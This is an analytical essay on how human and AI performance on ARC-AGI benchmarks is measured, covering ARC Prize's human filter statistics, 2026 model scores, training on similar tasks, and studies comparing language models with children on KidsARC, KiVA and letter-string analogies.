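ARC Prize's January 2026 revision of the paper keeps the two-person rule and does not mention the post. Like the 2025 version, it states that two independent testers completed every evaluation task. If these were new people, they would have caught most of the tasks that had passed by luck. However, the paper refers here to the chart of the original results, so it may only be restating the filter. In April 2026, ARC Prize announced that it had replaced the second-best player with the median player as its human standard for ARC-AGI-3.

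### How very hard tasks pass the filter

If one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, the chance that none solves it is (8/9)⁹, or about 35%. The chance that exactly one does is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 39%. That leaves a 26% chance that at least two succeed, in which case the task passes. The same calculation for other levels of difficulty gives the middle column below.

| Share of all people who can solve the task | Chance of passing with nine testers | Average share of testers who solved it, if it passed |
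|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 11% (one in nine) | 26% | 26% |
| 20% | 56% | 30% |
| 50% | 98% | 51% |

The last column shows that the filter also inflates measured solve rates. A task that one person in nine can solve passes only if more testers than expected happen to solve it. Among such tasks that pass, an average of 26% of testers will have solved each one, more than twice the true rate. ARC Prize calculated its human averages from the same results it used to choose the tasks, so those averages are somewhat too high for the hardest tasks. The effect almost disappears for tasks that half of people can solve.

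The number of ARC-AGI-2 tasks that passed the filter by luck depends on how hard the candidate tasks were. According to the LessWrong post, more than 300 candidates failed. If all 300 had been tasks that one person in nine can solve, we would expect about 107 similar tasks to have passed. The real number could be much lower, because many of the rejected tasks may have been ones that hardly anyone could solve, and those rarely pass. It could also be higher if many were only moderately hard. With seven testers instead of nine, the chance that a one-in-nine task passes falls from 26% to 18%.

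If ARC Prize repeated the whole study with new people, each task that had passed by luck would have the same odds as before, and about three-quarters of the one-in-nine tasks would fail. A new panel would therefore probably score less than 100% on the tasks the old panel had "solved".

### Model scores in November 2026

In May 2025, the best publicly available model solved 3% of ARC-AGI-2. The latest scores ARC Prize lists for the leading companies' models are very different.

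| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% |

For ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize tests models on 100 semi-private tasks, while the human average comes from the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize considers the public tasks easier than the private ones used in competitions. If the semi-private tasks are also harder, people would average less than 60% on them. Models get two attempts, so their scores should be compared with H-ARC's two-attempt figure.

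The comparison is closer for ARC-AGI-2, where the 60% human score and the model scores both refer to the 120 semi-private tasks and allow two attempts. However, ARC Prize marks a task as wrong when a model fails to produce an answer, but does not count a task against a person who never opened it. A human attempt also cost ARC Prize about $17, including the fee for turning up, while ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* accepts any system that costs less than $10,000 to run, or about $83 per task for a set of 120.

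None of this could reverse the result that the leading models are clearly more accurate on these tasks than the average person ARC Prize tested. GPT-6.2's score is equivalent to 115 of the 120 tasks, while a human average of 60% is equivalent to 72 and the more generous figure of 75% to 90.

It is harder to say how the models compare with the best people. Their 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is about one percentage point above the scores of two people, 97% and 98%, who worked on a different set of tasks. Ten models from three companies have now scored exactly 98.5%, which may mean that they all fail the same one or two tasks, or that those tasks have a faulty or ambiguous answer. In either case, the test can no longer rank solvers at this level.

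On ARC-AGI-2, participants attempted only about 33 test grids each. The top scorers would not give a reliable standard, because some would have been lucky. If each of the 407 participants had a 90% chance of solving any grid, about 13 would solve all 33. To measure how good the best people are, ARC Prize would have to invite its top scorers back and give them a full set of 120 new tasks.

### Training on similar tasks

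The people in ARC Prize's study had completed a tutorial on the interface, and most had probably never seen an ARC task, while the models may have trained on a great many. This difference matters a lot under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes experience into account, but little if the question is only who gets more tasks right.

A model could have seen the test tasks themselves. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to companies' servers to test their models, and acknowledges that this risks a leak. The private set is safer because competition entries run offline and no outside company sees the tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in December 2026, and that the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. These systems were different from the companies' models, but their results show that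 a score above 90% does not require leaked answers.

Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued in *ARC Prize 2025* that this was already raising scores on both static tests. A developer can have a model invent new ARC-style tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this could cover so many of the possible rules that few hidden tasks would be new to the model. ARC Prize also matched the public and hidden evaluation sets so that scores on them would be comparable, which makes the problem worse because practice on the public tasks is good preparation for the hidden ones.

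Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data must be well represented in what Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned. The model received ARC tasks as digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which colour each digit stands for. Yet in its written reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses. The conclusion seems right, since the colour code is arbitrary, but a model could learn the code from a few web pages about ARC without training on many tasks. The researchers could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate, or how many points it added to the model's score.

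An experiment on a much smaller model gives some idea of the size of the effect. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, started from an open model that the winners of the 2025 competition had built for ARC. Further training on 1,920 records of real tasks, together with better use of the available computing time, raised its semi-private ARC-AGI-2 score from 29% to 33%. Adding up to 95,993 computer-generated tasks brought no further gain.

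This might suggest that generated practice tasks help little, but the model's original builders had already relied heavily on them, so Nguyen and Trinh may have been adding to a supply that was already sufficient. The large commercial models could also learn more from the same material. On the other hand, a tiny network called CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks after training only on the puzzle it is solving. A solver can therefore handle some ARC tasks without exposure to similar ones, though this method reaches only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

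A model that has practised extensively still has to work out which rule fits a new set of demonstrations, as a person does after years of doing puzzles, so extensive practice would not mean that it had memorised its answers. Researchers could make the comparison more even by letting people practise on the 1,000 public training tasks before testing them. If people's average score then rose from 60% towards 90%, this would suggest that much of the models' present lead comes from having practised more.

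## KidsARC: comparing models with children

Psychologists have studied for decades how children's answers to analogies change with age. Young children often copy part of the puzzle, somewhat older children get the answer partly right, and from about the age of eight most answers at least follow the analogy. Children are therefore a useful comparison for AI models, because a model that makes the same mistakes as a particular age group might be approaching the puzzle in a similar way.

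Opiełka and colleagues tested this idea with KidsARC, a set of small ARC-style tasks that they gave to museum visitors aged 3 to 76 and to several dozen language models. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, before the first reasoning models, so their scores are out of date. The paper's argument about the models' mistakes is still worth examining, because researchers continue to infer how models reason from their wrong answers.

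### From association to analogy

A four-year-old who hears "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to …" may reply "egg", as Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* The child has associated chickens with eggs and ignored the horse and the stable. Older children and adults usually answer "chicken coop", which applies the relation between horse and stable to the chicken.

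Gentner (1990), in *Metaphor as Structure Mapping*, called this change the relational shift. In one experiment, children heard two dolls give different answers to questions such as why a cloud is like a sponge. One answer was that both are soft and fluffy, a similarity between the objects themselves. The other was that both hold water, a relation. Children aged four and five preferred the relational answer 61% of the time, compared with 69% at seven and eight and 89% among adults. Even the youngest group chose relational answers more often than chance, so the shift is a gradual change of emphasis.

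Gentner considered three explanations. Young children might lack some general mental capacity, they might not know that adults expect comparisons to be about relations, or they might know too little about the things being compared. Gentner favoured the last, partly because children do well with very familiar material. Four-year-olds, for example, can point to where a tree's knee would be. The psychologist Usha Goswami has argued against the idea of a relational shift, as Rattermann and Gentner (1998) acknowledge in *More evidence for a relational shift in the development of analogy*. Researchers therefore can't assume that a child who gives an associative answer is unable to reason by analogy.

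Children's answers to picture puzzles change in a similar way. In Stevenson and Hickendorff's (2018) *Learning to solve figural matrix analogies*, two blue elephants might become one yellow elephant facing the other way, and the child had to make the same changes to two blue horses. Children answered by dragging animals into an empty box. A child who put in two blue horses had copied the horses shown. One yellow horse facing the original way would be partly right, with two of the three changes made.

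Stevenson and Hickendorff tested 388 children aged 4 to 10 before and after training, and identified five phases. Most answers were copies in one phase and idiosyncratic in another. In the other three, children reasoned by analogy with increasing accuracy. The children's paths through the phases varied widely and followed no fixed sequence, although the researchers had expected most children to pass through them in order.

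Other studies also found uneven progress. Siegler and Svetina's *A microgenetic/cross-sectional study of matrix completion* (2002) found that children's errors became more varied shortly before they discovered the correct strategy. Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom's *Indicators of discontinuous change in the development of analogical reasoning* (1997) followed young schoolchildren over six months and found signs of a dip in performance and then a sudden jump. Opiełka and colleagues drew on this research for their age groups and two of their error types, copies and partly correct answers.

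### Sixteen puzzles in a museum

KidsARC has two sets of eight items. The Simple set, intended for children aged four to eight, uses 3×3 grids and ideas such as colour and position. The Concept set, intended for older children and adults, uses 5×5 grids and ideas from ConceptARC, such as inside and outside or completing a shape. Every item has one demonstration (grids A and B) and one test grid (C).

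Visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam solved the items on tablets, which probably suited the children. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), children who solved ARC puzzles on desktop computers found the repeated clicking cumbersome and preferred touchscreens. Everyone at the museum first worked through two examples, one to learn the controls and one with a simple analogy. Staff read the instructions aloud to younger children.

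Opiełka and colleagues also tried all 60 open models offered by the hosting company Together AI. Twenty failed to run, and the researchers added OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4V to the remaining 40, making 43 models. The models were given the grids as rows of digits from 0 to 9 (integer encoding), with a solved example before each item. People and models had one attempt per item and received no feedback.

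The researchers then excluded any person or model that gave no usable answer to more than two items in a set. For people, this meant leaving the grid empty. For models, it also covered all-black grids and output with no correctly formatted grid.

| Set | People tested | People kept | Models tested | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (3×3) | 155 | 144 | 43 | 26 |
| Concept (5×5) | 94 | 88 | 43 | 20 |

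This rule removed 6% to 7% of the people, but 40% of the models from the Simple set and 53% from the Concept set. Only models that could follow the format remained, so the published averages are probably higher than they would be for all 43 models.

### Accuracy by age

The table gives the average accuracy of each group. No children under six are in the results for the Concept set.

| Set | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12+ | Models |
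|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 17.2% | 49.8% | 73.9% | 80.4% | 33.2% |
| Concept | – | 56.2% | 74.0% | 64.8% | 11.9% |

On the Simple set, the average model scored between the two youngest groups. On the Concept set, it solved about one item in eight, and three items were not solved by any model. People did better than the models on every item except one in the Simple set.

Two of the Concept results are unexpected. Children aged six to eight did better on this set than on the easier Simple set, and the 12+ group scored nine points below those aged nine to eleven. The first result probably arose because younger children could choose whether to go on to the Concept set after finishing the Simple set. Those who did were likely to be keener or more able than average, and they had just practised on eight similar puzzles.

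The same practice, or help from their parents, may have raised the scores of some of the nine- to eleven-year-olds. The nine-point gap could also be due to chance. If scores within each age group had a standard deviation of 25 points, and the groups had 25 and 45 members, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about six points. The gap is therefore poor evidence that adults are worse than children at these puzzles. The evidence for the models' deficit on the Concept set is much stronger, since they scored 44 points below even the six- to eight-year-olds.

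### Copy, matrix, concept and other errors

Opiełka and colleagues sorted wrong answers into four types. One invented item can illustrate all four. In it, a red cell moves from the top left to the top right. Grid C has a green cell at the bottom left, so the intended answer has a green cell at the bottom right. Dashes stand for black cells.

| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
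| A | red, –, – | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| B | –, –, red | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| C | –, –, – | –, –, – | green, –, – |
| Intended answer | –, –, – | –, –, – | –, –, green |
| Copy error | –, –, – | –, –, – | green, –, – |
| Matrix error | red, –, red | –, –, – | green, –, – |
| Concept error | –, –, – | –, –, – | –, –, red |
| Other error | –, –, – | –, yellow, – | –, –, – |

A copy error reproduces one of the three given grids, here C. About 76% of the answers in this category were exact copies, and the rest differed by a few cells.

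A matrix error combines the given grids cell by cell. The answer in the table is a logical OR, D = A ∨ B ∨ C, which colours a cell in D if it is coloured in at least one of A, B and C. The OR does not determine which colour to use where two grids overlap. An OR of the grids was the third most common model answer to two Simple items. On another item, the most common model answer was, except for one cell, an exclusive OR, which colours a cell if it is coloured in an odd number of the grids. Some models seem to have done arithmetic on the colour codes. In one case, purple was 6 and teal was 4, and the answer contained orange, which was 2.

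Concept errors are partly correct answers, such as a cell that moves to the right place but has the wrong colour, or one that moves too far. Opiełka and colleagues took these errors as a sign that the solver had understood the concept but made a mistake in applying it. The "other" category covers everything else, including the idiosyncratic answers of very young children.

Two raters classified the wrong answers without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. They initially agreed on 75% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Raters choosing among four categories at random would agree about 25% of the time, so the categories are reasonably clear, but some answers could fit more than one. For instance, a copy of C with one cell out of place looks much like an answer in which the solver moved that cell but not far enough.

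Blind coding stops raters from favouring people or models, but it can't show that someone who made a "concept error" understood the concept. In the invented item, the rule "put a red cell at the right-hand end of the row" fits the only demonstration and gives the answer listed as a concept error, so the solver may have correctly applied an unintended rule. The categories also came partly from examining GPT-3's errors, so it isn't surprising that the matrix category suits models better than people. The researchers could have avoided this problem by defining the categories using one group of models and testing them on another.

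With these reservations, the pattern of errors was fairly clear. Copying was the most common error among children under nine and was much rarer in the older groups. "Other" errors were frequent among the youngest children and then disappeared. The models mostly made copy, matrix and "other" errors. They made more matrix errors than people did on the Concept set, and very few concept errors on either set.

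### Two valid answers to one item

Two Concept items had two valid answers, because a solver could either use the idea of inside and outside or simply remove certain rows or columns. Suppose A shows a square outline with a stray red cell above it in the top row, and B shows the outline alone. Both "remove everything outside the square" and "empty the top row" fit this change. If C has one stray cell in the top row and another in the bottom row, the first rule removes both, while the second removes only the top one.

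Of the 141 valid answers people gave to these items, 115 (82%) were conceptual. Only one of the models' seven valid answers was. This evidence is better than the error counts in one respect, because it compares only solvers who found a rule that works. If each model answer had independently had an 82% chance of being conceptual, the probability of getting at most one conceptual answer out of seven would be less than 1 in 4,000.

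However, the seven answers were not independent. Each model could contribute two, so they may have come from as few as four models, and many open models of the time were variants of the same few originals. The 20 models gave 40 answers to these items, and 33 were invalid. The digit format may also have mattered, since each row of the grid was a line of text and emptying a row is a simple edit. Opiełka and colleagues thought the numbers were too small for strong conclusions and recommended that researchers design more ambiguous items.

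### Is copying a shared fallback?

Opiełka and colleagues concluded that models and young children share a "fallback" strategy of copying. A fallback is what a solver does after failing to find a better answer. There is some evidence that young children use association this way. According to *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), they tend to revert to it when an analogy gets harder. To show the same for a model, researchers would need to find that it solves easy items by analogy and copies on hard ones. The KidsARC results instead suggest a difference between models. The models that relied mainly on copy and matrix answers had the lowest scores, while OpenAI's GPT models rarely copied even though they also failed many items.

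Copying is also an easy default, and solvers may copy for different reasons. A child may not have worked out how A relates to B, or may think that the task is to find something that goes with C. Children up to the age of eight tend to look at C first, and some ignore A and B altogether. Stevenson and Hickendorff pointed out that it is easier to see why a child would choose a copy from a list than why a child would build one. On KidsARC, though, copying a 3×3 grid with one coloured cell takes very little work. About a tenth of adults' wrong answers in H-ARC were also copies.

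A language model may copy C because it learns to predict text, which often repeats, and C is the last grid in the prompt before the answer. Children have no equivalent reason to copy. Researchers could test this explanation by putting C first and the demonstration after it. A model that repeats the latest text would then tend to copy B, while one that misunderstands the task would still copy C.

Researchers can check such explanations in children by observing more than their final answers. In *Aiming to Complete the Matrix*, Chen, Honomichl and colleagues (2016) tracked the eye movements of 69 children aged five to eight as they chose the missing picture in a 3×3 array. Children who looked along whole rows and columns solved more problems. In a second experiment, feedback that drew attention to the relations improved the performance and strategies of five- and six-year-olds. Opiełka and colleagues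 had only the models' final grids and gave the models no feedback, which might have shown whether the copying would stop.

A later study of word analogies came closer to testing association directly. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues compared eight language models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 on multiple-choice items. Given only the third word and the answer options, the models still solved most items, so they could often succeed without using the relation between the first two words. But the models' errors resembled each other far more than they resembled children's errors. If "association" can describe both groups even when they make different mistakes, the label is too broad to show that they share a strategy.

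The full pattern of KidsARC errors doesn't match any age group either. On the Simple set, the models' average accuracy fell between that of the three- to five-year-olds and the six- to eight-year-olds. Children begin to give partly correct answers at about this stage, but the models rarely did. The models also made matrix errors that earlier studies of children had not described. The Concept set had no results from children under six to compare with the models' results.

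For the same reason, Opiełka and colleagues' description of the models as being "in the early stages of learning" is misleading. A child who copies today may solve the puzzle after a few training sessions, and a change in the child's errors may be an early sign of this. The models in the study were not learning from one item to the next. The researchers also set nearly all of them to give their most probable answer every time, which hides any variety in their answers.

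### Number input, museum conditions and unequal models

Digits may have encouraged the matrix errors. A model that reads 6 and 4 might subtract one from the other, while a child who sees purple and teal has no reason to. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledged this but replied that GPT-4V had made many matrix errors even though it could see the items as pictures. The reply is weak because GPT-4V also received the digits and could have taken all its answers from them. The researchers gave it both because it had done worse with only the pictures.

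The museum setting affected the human results. Instructions varied, the room was noisy, and some parents helped their children even though the researchers had asked them not to. Opiełka and colleagues expected averaging across participants to reduce measurement errors, but recommended repeating the study under controlled conditions. Averaging reduces the effect of random disturbances such as noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of parents' help, which would usually raise scores and replace some of the children's copies with better answers. Unaided children might therefore have looked more like the models than these children did.

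Everyone saw the items in the same order, so people could improve with practice or become bored, and either would distort comparisons between early and late items. The models answered each item separately. Children who completed both sets counted as two participants, so the groups of 144 and 88 include some of the same children. This doesn't change either average, but it means the results from the two sets are not independent.

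The model average is a more serious problem because the museum visitors, although not representative, were at least a group of people, while the 43 models were simply those one company hosted in January 2024 plus three from OpenAI. The models' abilities also differed enormously. On the Concept set, the 20 remaining models gave about 19 correct answers out of 160. GPT-4 and an open model called Platypus2-70B-instruct did best, while others solved no items or almost none. With eight items in a set, a single answer changes a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, so even the ranking of individual models is unreliable.

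Extra training could also change a model's results quickly. Platypus2 is a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, trained further on logical reasoning problems that did not include ARC tasks. Llama 2 did too badly to meet the inclusion criteria, while Platypus2 matched GPT-4 on the Concept set. The extra training may have improved the model's reasoning, or it may have taught the model to answer in the required format, revealing an ability it already had.

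### Later results

The only later scores on these items appear to come from a solver that is not a language model, described in Joffe and Eliasmith's (2025) *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. It divides a grid into objects and searches for the simplest set of actions, such as moving or recolouring, that explains the demonstration. Joffe and Eliasmith counted nine Simple items and presented each in two arrangements, the usual one and one with B and C exchanged. The solver got 12 of the resulting 18 problems right, and three of the eight Concept items.

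The solver found actions that explained the demonstration in 17 of the 18 Simple items and seven of the eight Concept items, so it usually had a rule that fitted, but often the wrong one. Its 67% on the Simple set falls between the scores of the six- to eight-year-olds and the nine- to eleven-year-olds, but this doesn't show that it reasons like children of those ages. Joffe and Eliasmith compared their solver with the model averages from 2024, so their results don't show how newer language models would do.

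Results on related tasks suggest that the best of them would do very well on KidsARC. The leading commercial models now solve more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are far harder than any in KidsARC. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on tasks about the concept of above and below. Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 75% of them, while Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B solved 7%. An average over these eight models would be as uninformative as the average in KidsARC.

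Opiełka and colleagues inferred from their results that language models "fail to grasp underlying concepts". This is out of date as a general claim about what such models can solve, but the format in which they receive the puzzles may still matter. In December 2025, the University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* quoted Claire Stevenson, one of the KidsARC researchers, as saying that language models "still have a lot of trouble understanding visual puzzles". By then the best models had already scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-2, but they received the puzzles as digits. Researchers can compare models with young children on actual pictures using other tests, such as *KiVA*, which shows transformations of everyday objects to children aged three to five.

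If current models solve nearly all the KidsARC items, they will make too few mistakes for researchers to repeat the error analysis. The ambiguous items would still be useful, because even a very able solver has to choose between two valid answers. With 50 such items instead of two, researchers could measure how often each model chooses the conceptual answer and whether its choices are closer to those of children or adults.

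## Breaking an analogy into stages and changing its materials

When a child in the KidsARC study copied the test grid, the researchers saw only the finished answer. The child might have missed the change from A to B, or noticed it but been unable to apply it to C. Researchers can look for the point of failure by asking a separate question about each stage. They can also test whether a solver's success depends on familiar materials, such as particular letters or pictures, by changing them and keeping the relation the same.

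### What changed, how it changed and what follows

Eunice Yiu and colleagues divided analogies into stages in *KiVA*, short for "Kid-inspired Visual Analogies". It contains 4,300 transformations of household objects and toys. Each trial begins with two pictures of an object, before and after a change, and then has up to three multiple-choice questions:

- What changed? The options might be size, number, orientation or nothing.
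- How did it change? For size, the options are bigger, smaller or no change.
- Which of three before-and-after pairs, all showing a different object, has the same change?

The main set, which is also called KiVA, is for children and adults. A harder set, KiVA-adults, adds further changes.

| Type of change | KiVA | Added in KiVA-adults |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Object turns red, green or blue | Object turns yellow or grey |
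| Size | Height and width both double or halve | Only the height or only the width changes |
| Number | One or two objects appear or disappear | The number is multiplied or divided by two or three |
| Rotation | 90 or 180 degrees | 45 or 135 degrees |
| Reflection | Across one axis | Across both axes |

The sets also differ in how the new object starts out. In KiVA, it starts with the same number, size and orientation as the example. If one toy becomes two in the example, the new object also goes from one to two, so "add one", "double" and "end up with two" all lead to the same choice. A young child who pays more attention to how things look than to relations could choose correctly by matching the final pictures. In KiVA-adults, the starting values differ, which rules out many of these shortcuts.

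Yiu and colleagues tested 250 adults online and 42 children aged three to five on the main set. Each child did ten trials, two for each type of change, so there were 84 child trials per type. Everyone had to pass a practice trial within three attempts. Another 40 adults and ten children tried KiVA-adults, and none of those children did better than chance. The added changes may have been too hard for them, or they may have needed the shortcuts that the main set allows.

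Adults were almost perfect at every stage of both sets. Children did better than chance at every stage of the main set, with similar results for all types of change except rotation, which was slightly harder. The researchers compared them with four multimodal models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V, and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. All four could usually tell what had changed, and o1, GPT-4V and MANTIS were better than the children at recognising colour changes and rotations. The models were generally worse at saying how the object had changed, and worse still at choosing the matching pair.

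LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS did no better than chance at that last stage. The strongest model, o1, did well on colour and size but worse than the children on number and reflection. On KiVA-adults, it came close to adults only on colour.

The types of change on which o1 made more errors were also harder for children and slower for adults. Yiu and colleagues found this intriguing but did not take it as evidence that models and people work in the same way. They also tested a vision model trained only on images, and it too did better with colour and size than with number and orientation. The shared order of difficulty may therefore come from the pictures, since a change of colour is easier to spot than a reflection.

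### Guessing and dependence between stages

With four meaningful options, a solver who guesses what changed will be right 25% of the time. For the other two questions, which have three options, the figure is 33%. (These figures leave out the extra option "doesn't apply".) If a solver knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score on a three-option question is

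*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 3

A score of 50% therefore corresponds to knowing only 25% of the answers. The formula may not suit the children's answers to the verbal questions. Yiu and colleagues describe every question as multiple choice, but the children's script reads, "What do you think the change is?" If children replied in their own words, they were less likely to guess correctly.

Repeating a trial also helps to detect guessing. The researchers ran each trial three times on each model, with the options in a new order each time. A solver choosing at random among three answers would pick the same one all three times in only one trial out of nine, on average. The models were least consistent when choosing the matching pair for number, rotation and reflection, so they probably guessed often there.

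Solvers were asked how an object had changed only on trials where they had correctly identified what changed, so the "how" scores cover different trials for different solvers. Suppose one solver identifies the type of change in 90 of 100 trials and describes 72 of those changes correctly, while another identifies 40 and describes 36 correctly. The second solver scores 90% on the "how" question and the first only 80%, even though the first correctly described twice as many changes.

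The "how" question also reveals whether the solver's earlier answer was right. For example, a solver who guessed "size" and is then offered "bigger" and "smaller" can infer that the guess was correct. To avoid this, a researcher could ask some solvers only one of the questions.

Yiu and colleagues tested a further 200 adults and 20 children without either verbal question, using only number, rotation and reflection. Adults were as accurate without the questions as with them, but slower, and children were less accurate. The verbal questions had therefore helped the children solve the analogies, as well as measuring how they did it. The questions made o1 better at rotations and worse at reflections, and made no difference on number.

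The models were worse at choosing the matching pair than at describing the change, which looks like a failure to apply a known rule to a new object. To test this, the researchers told the models the correct rule in a sample of trials involving number, rotation or reflection. The models still often chose the wrong pair, so finding the rule was not their only difficulty.

However, the final question also requires more looking, because the solver has to recognise the change in the example and then in up to three other pairs. A model that correctly identifies the change in any one pair 80% of the time would identify all four only 41% of the time if its errors were independent. The model wouldn't always need all four to choose correctly, but misreading the options could explain some of the drop. A researcher could check this by asking "How did it change?" about each option separately.

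Trials in which nothing changed also suggest a problem with the models' perception. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change in every such trial, and only o1, of the four models, recognised "no change" for all types.

### Later models and a purpose-built network

Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, gave 700 KiVA tasks to three newer or updated models. The last column of the table multiplies each model's three scores to show how often it would get all three questions right if success at each stage were independent of success at the others.

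| Model | What changed | How it changed | New object | All three correct | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 35.1% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 81.0% | 39.3% | 30.7% | 31.6% |

The last two columns are almost the same for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these models were hardly more likely to choose the right pair for the new object when they had described the change correctly. We would expect some connection simply because some changes are easier to see than others. A correct description from either model is therefore poor evidence that it used the rule it described to make its choice. By the formula above, Claude's 39.3% is what a solver would score if it knew about 9% of the answers and guessed the rest.

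Das and colleagues also added a separate step that identified the type of change and passed it to the model as a hint. Claude's score for the new object rose from 39% to 57%, while its score for describing the change rose by only one point. The model may already have been able to recognise many of the changes but failed to use them until the prompt named them. The hints also came with extra computation, which could account for part of the gain. KiVA is public, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had been trained on it.

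Training specifically for KiVA improves performance on it very substantially. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) reports on a KiVA competition held at a computer vision workshop in 2025. The runner-up, described in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025), was a network with only 22.7 million adjustable values. It turns the change between two pictures into a list of numbers, does the same for each option, and picks the option whose list is most similar. After about 1.3 million training examples, most newly generated, it solved every test item at the easy level, which corresponds to the children's set, and 95.9% of items overall.

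The network compares relations, so it would be unfair to call its method a trick. But it never states a rule or produces a picture of its own, and it was trained on the same types of change that appear in the test. The children got ten trials and no such training. The network could therefore get a perfect score on the multiple-choice question with a method quite unlike a child's.

Solvers could instead produce the answer themselves, as in ARC. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports an experiment in which Google's Veo models generated the transformed object. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then matched the result to the closest of KiVA's three options. This stops the solver from choosing by elimination, but even a meaningless picture gets matched to one of the options, so it can be scored as correct by luck. Letting Gemini answer "none of them" would make the test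 stricter.

There appear to be no published KiVA scores for models released in 2026. The results above help in interpreting staged tests, but they may therefore be weak evidence of what the best current models can do with pictures.

### The same relations in three alphabets

KiVA applies each change to a new object that is as familiar as the old one. A transfer test keeps the relation but replaces the materials with unfamiliar ones. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* uses this design, although with letter strings rather than visual puzzles. Claire Stevenson and colleagues published it in 2026 but tested models from 2024.

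In one problem, *a b* changes to *a c*, and the solver has to change *g h* in the same way. The expected answer is *g i*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Five problems used the Latin alphabet, five used the same relations in the Greek alphabet, and five used them in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The symbol list included @, %, ! and ^ in that order, so @ % would change to @ !.

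The researchers tested 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults. They ran each of four language models about 55 times, shifting the letters to vary the items. The table shows average accuracy.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
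| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

People did about equally well in all three alphabets, while every model got worse. Everyone saw the Latin alphabet first and the symbols last, with the same relations in the same order. Practice could therefore have hidden some difficulty people had with the symbols. The models had their earlier questions and answers in the prompt, so they could have benefited too, but their accuracy still fell.

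The models in this study could write no more than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room for intermediate steps, so the results don't show how reasoning models would do. Some of the models' answers that were scored as wrong also followed a valid rule. For instance, changing *g h* to *g c* fits the example if the rule is "replace the last letter with *c*". Such literal answers made up between 5% and 21% of the models' responses, while people never gave them. Counting them as correct would raise Gemma's overall accuracy from 38% to 59%.

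### Why accuracy can drop with new materials

A drop in performance when symbols replace letters has at least three possible causes. The solver may have learned patterns among familiar letters without learning an abstract rule such as "move the last item one place along". It may have trouble reading or writing the new symbols. Or it may understand the relation but fail at a step needed to apply it, such as finding which symbol comes after % in the list.

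A researcher could distinguish these causes by giving the same solver three more tasks with the same symbols. The table shows the results we would expect from each cause alone.

| Cause of the drop | Copies the symbols | Finds the next symbol when asked | Solves the analogy when told which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstract rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trouble with the symbols themselves | No | No | No |
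| Failure to find the next symbol | Yes | No | Yes |

Stevenson and colleagues ran controls similar to the first two tasks. The models had no trouble with analogies that only required repeating a symbol, so they could read and write the symbols and carry over at least one simple relation. Llama did well when asked directly for the symbols before or after a given one in Latin and Greek, but poorly with the symbol list. Its drop on the analogies may therefore come largely from this auxiliary step. Claude answered these questions well in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies still fell from 68% to 46%.

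This doesn't prove that Claude lacked an abstract rule. It may have been able to find the next symbol when asked only for that, but not while also working out the relation and applying it within ten tokens. Another control supports the idea that the list itself caused trouble. The researchers rearranged the same symbols into the order of their standard computer codes, which was probably in Claude's training data. In this smaller test, Claude's accuracy rose from 40% to 72%, the same as for Greek. But GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 60%, so the order can't explain every model's drop.

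An ARC-style version of this test could avoid part of the problem. Most ARC rules don't depend on a memorised order of colours, so a researcher could change the colours or shapes in a task without making the solver look anything up. If accuracy still fell, the auxiliary step would be less likely to explain the drop.

### Replies to the claim that models can't transfer

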